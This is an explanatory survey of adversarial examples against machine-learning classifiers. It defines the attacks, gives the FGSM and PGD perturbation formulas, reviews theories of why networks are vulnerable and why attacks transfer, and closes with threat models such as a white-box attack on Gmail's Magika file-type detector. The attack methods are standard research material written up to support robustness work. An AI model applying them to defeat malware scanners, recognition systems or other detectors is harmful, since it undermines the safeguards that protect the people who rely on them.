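# Adversarial Examples in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems, and Interaction Design That Tolerates Them

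## What an adversarial example is and why users cannot see one coming

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, without changing the right answer. In *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019) pasted computer-generated moths onto pictures of STOP signs and ran them through a classifier, a program that sorts pictures of road signs by type. The classifier's output was "Speed Limit 80", although a driver would see a STOP sign with a moth resting on it.

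The classifier was a research model with a reported accuracy of 95.7%. The team made the moths with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one produces convincing imitations. Here it imitated photographs of Costa Rican moths, and an extra term in the training steered it towards patches that also produced the wrong label. The faster of two methods produced 100 working images in about six minutes when the patch covered a quarter of the picture, but 20,000 rounds of computation produced none when the patch covered less than 2%.

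The experiment used only digital images, without a camera or a car. Yakura later described the result in *Failure-Resistant Intelligent Interaction for Reliable Human-AI Collaboration* as making autonomous cars misread the sign, which is more than the experiment showed. The team also assumed that the moth would not look odd to drivers, without asking any.

### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

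A digital image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a grey picture has one number, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and each pixel of a colour picture has three. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, every picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide each number by 255 to put it between 0 and 1. A plain image classifier has no other information, such as a map or a record of what stood at a junction the day before.

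What comes out is a second list, with one number for each possible label. A typical network first computes a raw score z for every label and then applies a function called softmax, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(label i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N)]

Suppose the raw scores for STOP, Yield and Speed Limit 80 are 5, 2 and 1. Softmax converts them to about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. STOP has the largest number, so it becomes the answer, and 0.94 is its confidence score.

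The confidence score looks like a probability of being right, and sometimes it can be read as one. A model is calibrated on a given population of inputs if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Such a model can be right on 94% of the ordinary road photographs it scores at 0.94 and still be wrong on every image an attacker has prepared, because those images come from a different population.

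Attackers also have a reason to keep altering an input until the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence. If the input only just crosses the line between two labels, the defender can easily stop it by shifting the decision threshold a little, as *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) includes high confidence in its description of adversarial examples, and traces the weakness mainly to the near-linear way networks respond to their inputs.

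### How to measure a change

The perturbation is the list of differences between each number in the altered input and the matching number in the original. To compare perturbations, researchers use a norm, a rule that reduces each list to a single size. The most common norm for images, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that a test allows the attacker.

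*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives 8/255 as the typical ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in an image, but each by no more than 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, the usual budget is much larger, at 0.3 of the range, or about 76 steps.

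Other norms rank the same changes differently, so a limit on the size of a change is almost meaningless unless the norm is stated. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers by eight steps gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Switching only one number from 0 to 255 gives a size of 1 under both, so the first change is much smaller under ℓ∞ but larger under ℓ2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. Biggio and colleagues used it to cap the total grey-level change to a 784-pixel digit at 5,000 steps, which would allow turning about 20 pixels from black to white or shifting every pixel by six steps.

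The moth would exceed the usual ℓ∞ limits, since it can completely change the pixels it covers. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) regard the idea that adversarial examples must involve minimal changes as the field's main misconception about these attacks. Tiny perturbations are useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but an attacker can make as large a change as people will overlook.

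### The definition, and a condition that is easy to miss

Write x for the original input, c(x) for its true label and f(x) for the model's answer. Let S be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Starting from an input that the model gets right, an altered input x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example when three things hold:

- δ belongs to S, so the change is one the attacker may make;
- c(x′) = c(x), so the right answer is the same as before;
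- f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the model's answer is now wrong.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the set S represents the attacker's power to manipulate the input. It usually contains every perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. This definition is convenient, but it often stands in for a set that is harder to define. According to *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), the true set can be difficult to describe mathematically, and "anything a driver would take for a moth" is surely an example.

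The middle condition causes the most trouble. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found researchers using three definitions, which compare the new answer f(x′) with the model's old answer, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. The three agree if the model was right about the original and small changes never alter the true label. Otherwise they can disagree. For example, if a model misreads a 3 as an 8 and a perturbation makes it answer "3", the answer has changed but is now correct, so only the first definition is met.

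Altering an image can also change its correct label. In one demonstration, Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. Their plain attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7, so the classifier was clearly wrong. When they added a term that favoured inputs similar to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and it was no longer obvious whether the classifier was wrong. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) handles this by defining the correct label of any image as the one a human would likely give it. Few experimenters can ask a human about every altered image, though, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original image's label, as most tests do. This causes few problems at a budget of 8/255, but at large budgets it can count some images as model errors even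 though a person would agree with the model.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within a stated budget. Testers cannot try every perturbation, so they run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the model still gets right. The figure they report is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy unless a proof backs it.

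### Errors of other kinds

The road-sign classifier gets about one ordinary sign in 23 wrong even without an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes such errors from attacks, and an earlier experiment supports the distinction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to the digits on which they had trained a small network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a 0-to-1 scale, caused no errors. Perturbations computed for that network were smaller, averaging 0.058, yet they made it misclassify every digit. Under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network still labeled about half of them correctly. A model's accuracy on ordinary or noisy inputs is therefore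 a poor guide to its accuracy on inputs chosen by an attacker.

A shift in the data is also a different problem. Vassilev and colleagues call data "out-of-distribution" when it comes from a different time than the training data, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment. A classifier trained on German road signs in summer may do badly in snow, or in Japan. The snow is not a deliberate attack on the model, and it affects all the signs alike.

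Poisoning does involve an attacker, who acts earlier by tampering with the training data. This puts an error into the model, whereas an adversarial example exploits one already there. The distinction is less clear with backdoors, where the attacker corrupts a model in training so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen mark appears. Biggio and Roli reproduce a case in which a marked stop sign is classified as a speed-limit sign. To a driver, that sign and the one with the moth would be the same kind of event, but the remedies differ because the backdoor requires a clean model.

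### Where the idea came from

Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen words could get spam past a filter while leaving the message readable. The modern form appeared in 2013, in work by two other groups. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security and attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They used the gradient, which shows how strongly each input number pushes the output up or down, and found that adding five to ten keywords to a file was nearly always enough to get it past a simple linear detector. Szegedy and colleagues instead wanted to find out what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a label, expecting it to visibly transform the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible. These changes made a well-known image network label a series of photographs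 "ostrich", though it had recognised the originals correctly. The team named the altered images adversarial examples, a term still in use.

### What the user has to go on

"The user" can mean several people. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the operator, who gives a system inputs and receives its outputs, from the "executor", who makes decisions based on those outputs, and the "decision-subject", whom the decisions affect. At a bank, a clerk enters the loan application, senior staff have already decided how to act on the risk score, and the applicant gets the loan or is refused. A driver using a route planner on a phone fills all three roles. The roles are less clear in medicine. A doctor usually operates the diagnostic aid and relies on it, but the patient has the final say on treatment, and Tomsett and colleagues say they disagreed about who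 counts as the executor.

The senior banker may see only a score. The applicant sees only the decision, although an applicant who has worked out how to game the system is also the attacker. The clerk sees the raw input but cannot tell which detail affected the score. A malware scanner gives its user even less information, because it shows no warning for either a harmless file or a malicious one it misses.

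Examining the raw input does not help much if the attacker has prepared for it. The best direct evidence comes from an audio study by Yakura and colleagues, who added synthetic birdsong to recordings of a person saying "yes" or "no" and caused a speech classifier to output "stop". They played two of the clips to 25 people recruited online and asked them to write down the words and anything abnormal. All 25 wrote down what the speaker had said. Six mentioned birds, and none found the clips suspicious. The test was small and the clips were short, but these listeners had the raw input and were asked to look for problems, which is more than most users get.

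Most interfaces do not let a careful user probe the model by trying slightly different inputs to see whether the answer holds. Even if they did, there would be too many inputs to try. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, which allows about 10^3,780 pictures around a single original. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input will hardly ever hit, but an attacker can find them by computing where to look.

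### From altered input to harm

When someone alters an input and the model errs, the error causes harm only if a person or another program accepts the answer, someone or something acts on it, and the action does damage. For the moth sign to cause a crash, the patch would have to work through a real camera, the car's software would have to accept "Speed Limit 80" without checking it against a map or an earlier frame, the car would have to drive on through the junction, and another vehicle would have to be there. Yakura and colleagues demonstrated only the model's error.

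Tolerance is the property of a whole system, users included, that a model error seldom becomes a harm. It is a close relative of what Yakura calls "failure-resistant" interaction, in which users keep enough control to cope when the model malfunctions. The chain can be written as a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(acceptance) × P(action) × P(damage)

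If the values for a single attempt were 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, which are invented here for illustration, their product would be 0.036. Better training that halves the error rate would lower the product to 0.018. A better display or a second reader that halves the rate at which people accept wrong answers would lower it by the same amount, so a model and an interface can be judged on the same scale.

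However, the probabilities must be the ones that hold under attack, which may be much worse than the everyday ones. A reviewer who catches nine in ten ordinary errors may catch fewer of those designed to get past a reviewer. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.036 probability of causing harm, 50 independent attempts have an 84% chance of causing harm at least once, provided that nobody notices the failures and shuts the attacker out.

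## Why a small change can flip a confident prediction

Changes too small to see at any single pixel can add up to a large effect on a classifier's output if they all push it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect.

### Many small changes, one large sum

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

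score = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + b

Suppose a positive score means STOP and a negative score means Speed Limit 80. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 numbers. Suppose also that the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average magnitude of 0.01, and that the attacker may change each number by 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

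The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all 150,528 together lower it by 5.9, so a picture that scored +3 now scores −2.9. In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs.

Random changes of the same size have little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or 0.015. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can produce a shift √n times as large, here 388 times. This is also why the random noise in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment did so little damage.

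Natural pictures are closer to the random case. Their pixel values are typically over a hundred times larger than this perturbation, yet if those values had no relation to the signs of the weights, the score would usually have a magnitude of only about 2. The model is vulnerable because a computed perturbation lines up with the weights better than a natural picture does. A larger picture does not always widen this gap. Repeating every pixel, for instance, increases the picture's and the perturbation's contributions to the score by the same factor.

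Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each image has only 784 pixels, so the attack had to change each pixel by much more, a quarter of the full range from black to white.

### From a moderate score to near-certainty

The score of +3 can be read as a difference, the raw score for STOP minus the raw score for Speed Limit 80. With two classes, softmax depends only on that difference, d:

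p(STOP) = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)]

A difference of 3 gives 95% confidence in STOP, the correct answer, while a difference of −2.9 gives about 95% confidence in Speed Limit 80, which is wrong.

Because of the exponential, each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A shift of 5.9 therefore multiplies them by about 366, enough to turn odds of 20 to 1 for STOP into 18 to 1 against. The answer looks unsure only within a narrow band of differences. Confidence in the leading class stays below about 73% when the difference is between −1 and +1, and a shift of 5.9 can move the difference from one side of that band to the other.

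The curve is almost flat near the top of the scale. Score differences of 5 and 10 give confidences of 99.3% and 99.995%, which look similar on a screen, although the second takes twice as large a shift to undo. In this example, even the second prediction can be flipped, because a budget of 2/255 moves the score by 11.8. That turns a difference of 10 into −1.8, or 86% confidence in the wrong class. Calibration can lower these confidences by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, but this does not change which class comes first.

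### Computing the perturbation for a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights from input to output. The attacker uses the gradient instead. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is low when a network with parameters θ confidently gives input x its correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x lists how fast the loss would rise with each input number. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

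x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, so every input number with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full ε. This is exactly the attack worked out above for a two-class linear model, but it is an approximation for a deep network because it treats the loss as linear for changes of up to ε. The attack takes little compute, since the software that trains the network already calculates gradients in much the same way.

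With a perturbation limit of 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Changing the pixel values of a full-size photograph by the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride. Mądry and colleagues write it as:

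x^(t+1) = Π[x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y))]

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from the original input or from a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient at the current point, which may differ from the gradient at the original.
3. It moves every number by α, a fraction of the budget.
4. It applies the projection Π, which returns any number that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value, and then goes back to step 2.

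Suppose a pixel has the value 120, can change by at most 8, and moves by 2 at each step. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection puts it back at 128. If the sign changes when the pixel reaches 124, the next step moves it back to 122. The one-step method cannot make this correction.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. For each image, the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were far apart. An ordinary network therefore has many separate adversarial examples within the same perturbation budget, and a first-order attack, which relies on gradients, finds ones with similar loss wherever it starts. This consistency is one reason PGD became the usual way to generate altered images for training defences.

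### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network becomes more confident as its inputs become stranger. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its raw scores are exactly linear.

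If we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the raw score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The differences between class scores grow linearly with α, so softmax pushes the leading class's probability towards 100%. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

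Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some label. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they cut the values back to the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images.

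A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a small RBF network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attack did badly even on their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a milder remedy, which gives the network an extra class that comes to dominate as inputs move away from the data.

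Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, so it does not explain why adversarial examples exist, since these usually lie close to real images. It does show that nothing in standard training reduces confidence on unfamiliar inputs. When they attacked ordinary networks, average confidence was higher on the attacked images than on normal ones. For CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, it was 99.9% on attacked images and 75.1% on normal ones.

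### How far the linear account goes

The one-step method's success is evidence that networks are at least roughly linear near their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the ten raw scores for an image of a digit as they moved the image along the attack direction, and the scores changed in conspicuously straight segments.

Later measurements ruled out the strict version of the idea, that a network is exactly linear between an image and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points at which a network passes from one linear region to another. A normal image and its attacked version lay in different regions, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which would not happen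 if the network were linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that PGD's advantage over the one-step method also suggests nonlinearity, because repeated steps would gain nothing on a linear function.

The weaker claim that many small effects add up still holds, even though the slope changes along the way. But the linear account doesn't explain why training produces slopes that are steep in directions people cannot see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation based on the position of the decision boundary, the surface where the model changes its answer. Natural images vary very little in some directions, and a boundary can tilt along such a direction so that it passes very close to all of them without misclassifying any.

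### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Perhaps the steep directions are there because they help. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

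E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse its prediction. In an invented example, cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1. A number describing ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right about 84% of the time. A faint texture averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. Training for accuracy will favour the texture. But a shift of only 0.04 gives a typical cat the texture of a typical dog, whereas its ear shape would have to shift by 2 to match a typical dog's.

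Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features. They took each training image, picked a different target class, and changed the image slightly until a standard network gave it the target label. They then relabelled the image with the target, so a slightly altered photo of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

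| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned something true about cats from pictures in which people saw no cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cat photographs.

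One objection is that the perturbations may also have slightly altered the visible, robust features. Gabriel Goh showed that these changes can account for a small part of the accuracy when the targets are random, but they cannot easily account for the last row of the table. In that row, every dog might be labeled "cat", so the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer, and a network relying on them would do worse than guessing.

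In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust network. Standard training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy, so the robustness came from the data rather than the training method.

The experiments show that non-robust features can cause adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept these as a different kind. People also evidently have some access to the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay on this work, cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, and did better than chance for most of the images. However, guessing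 the computer's label is easier than seeing the image that way.

### Too little data

The relabelling experiment is evidence against the simplest version of another explanation, that networks have seen too few examples. In that version, the fragile patterns are accidents of a particular training set. But the patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied helped a network label new photographs, which accidental patterns would not do.

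Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in certain simple models with bell-curve data in d dimensions, learning a robust classifier requires many more examples than learning an ordinarily accurate one, by a factor that grows roughly with √d. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, but the theorem does not give an exact multiplier for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues point to some practical support for the result, since robust training improves when researchers add large numbers of synthetic images.

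This result explains why robustness is hard to achieve with the data available, but not why an ordinary network learns fragile features, so it is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

### Room for errors in many dimensions

Some theorists think the geometry of high-dimensional space would produce adversarial examples whatever features a network had learned. Suppose that inputs follow a standard bell curve in each of 150,528 directions, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Two typical inputs are about 549 units apart in straight-line distance, yet at least half of all inputs are within 2.4 units of an error, whatever the shape of the region where the errors occur.

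Results for untrained networks also suggest that predictive features are not the whole cause of adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that they exist for networks with random weights, which have learned no features from data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the theory to most convolutional networks, long the standard design for images.

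However, photographs do not follow a bell curve in every direction. The number of dimensions also cannot explain why some networks are much more robust than others on the same images. The CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all had 3,072 inputs, yet their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to about 71%.

They proposed a different measure, the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. To explore the region for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident that it saw a cat. They repeated this many times and calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

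dimension = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives 20. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, it gave about 10. For the images that a standard network accepted as that class, it gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, it gave more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP's region for a string of gibberish was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

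A random point tends to be close to a region that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region includes the term (D − d)/6 and a second term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. For comparison, two random points have an expected squared distance of 512.

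Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, although even the most robust still had regions of about 250 dimensions. The correlation is clear but may not be causal, because every search began at random noise, which varies in all directions. If a network needs only a small change to classify noise as a cat, the resulting images will still be mostly noise and will still vary in all directions. The high dimension and the short distance from noise to the class region may therefore be two measurements of the same fragility. Showing that the high dimension causes the short distance would require reducing the dimension directly and checking whether robustness increases.

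### More features than dimensions

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked for the cause in how networks store features. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of activations, and many researchers model a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. ResNet-18, a common image network, scores 1,000 classes from a layer of this size, so the directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

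Overlap causes interference. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1, then the reading for feature j is:

reading_j = a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_i · v_j)

Unrelated features usually add little to the network's reading for "cat", because only a few features are active in a natural image. An attacker can activate many at once, and their small contributions then add up inside the network, as in the linear argument. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the reading for "cat".

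Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to pack 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features sat in opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced the packing. Superposition cannot be measured directly in ResNet-18, so they used a second network to break its activations down into separate features. PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The one-step attack raised it only to 128, so extra active features cannot be the only sign of an attack. They also had no way to alter superposition in ResNet-18 and see how its robustness changed.

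Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. For a simple network, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k should be proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_k and w_j are the directions for the two classes. They used an artificial task in which the right answer is always the class with the largest total of certain inputs, so they could check that a perturbation had not changed the true label. PGD, which had no access to the formula, found almost the same directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts failed to produce a single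 adversarial example.

Results on real images were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and passed the ten classes through a narrow layer. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would change the scores of other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps implied. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough dimensions for ten classes before their final layer, yet the standard one that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 0%. Interference may still occur in earlier layers, where it is harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient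 for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon its non-robust features. The network then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less. In the paper's experiments, networks trained this way dropped more features, and the dropped features had interfered more with the rest.

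The evidence favours a combination of causes. A tiny change can have a large result because many small effects add up. The relabelling experiment gives the best evidence for why trained image networks are sensitive to particular changes. The superposition explanation gives the most precise predictions, but so far they hold best in networks that researchers built to have a lot of superposition.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

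A transfer attack uses a perturbation computed on one model to fool another. This would seldom work if each model had its own random flaws. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from random starting points and combined their predictions. Perturbations aimed at one network gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations aimed at all twelve.

The linear account explains this because the attacker does not need the second model's exact weights. In the example with 150,528 inputs, if a second model has weights of the same size but their signs match the first model's for only a fraction q of the inputs, a perturbation built on the first model shifts the second model's score by (2q − 1) times the shift in the first model's score, which is 47 at a budget of 8/255. If just 55% of the signs match, the second model's score shifts by 4.7, still enough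 to turn +3 into −1.7. Two models trained on the same task are likely to agree at least that much.

This account also predicts that different models will choose the same wrong label, and that more linear models will agree more often. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples against a deep network, then tested them on a linear classifier and on an RBF network, chosen as the non-linear contrast. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The order matches the prediction, though the RBF figure is high for a non-linear model.

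If non-robust features are the cause, attacks transfer because different networks learn the same useful patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks made with the ResNet-50. Five designs is a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results. Nakkiran provides independent support: he built adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

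The other two accounts explain transfer less well. High-dimensional geometry implies that every model has errors close by, but not that different models share them. If adversarial examples came from accidents of a particular training set, attacks should transfer poorly between models trained on different data, but Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer even then. Schmidt and colleagues' result about the amount of data needed doesn't clearly imply that attacks will or won't transfer.

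If superposition explains adversarial examples, attacks should fail to transfer between networks that arrange their features at different angles to one another. When the angles match, the same perturbation is best against both networks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs in their artificial task were correlated, since networks tend to place features that occur together so that they interfere less. With unrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33%, and a pattern of correlation across all the classes raised it to 98%. Their vision transformers, trained on real photographs from different random starts, also developed closely matching overlaps between classes, with correlations of 0.80 or more, so attacks should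 transfer between them if this explanation is right.

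## What attackers want, know and can change

An attack that transfers between models does harm only if someone wants the second model to fail and can get an altered input to it. A threat model states what attackers want, know, can reach and can change, and what resources they have.

In the current NIST terminology report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses similar categories and argues for adding cost, because attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend. Access to the product and freedom to change the input are also worth treating as separate capabilities. For example, a spammer can write any message but may never learn how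 the filter scored it.

### Goals beyond the wrong label

An attacker may want to make a model useless for everyone, make it fail only on chosen inputs, or extract secrets from it. Security specialists call these attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality, respectively, and adversarial examples are attacks on integrity.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also separates targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. Someone impersonating an employee at a face-recognition gate needs the system to name that employee, while someone illegally streaming a boxing match only needs to stop a copyright detector from recognising it.

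An attacker usually wants the wrong label as a means to some other goal, and there may be an easier way to reach that goal. Earlier researchers imagined a criminal altering a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a bank teller who compared the machine's photograph with the transaction would soon reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery might work better. Similarly, a driver who makes a traffic camera misread a number plate may only trigger a human review, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph also stops the reviewer from reading the plate. According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), actual attackers mostly use simple tactics like these.

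### What each attack needs from a product

A white-box attack needs the model's parameters, which companies usually keep secret. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) rates such attacks as impractical against most companies, since an intruder who can steal a model probably has easier ways to do damage.

Some companies publish their models' parameters. Gmail used a program called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had also released Magika as open-source software with the same parameters, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could compute a white-box attack on their own copy. Antivirus programs run on customers' computers, where an attacker can reverse-engineer them. Security lapses can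 also expose a model. One facial-recognition company misconfigured a web service and left its code and training data open to anyone.

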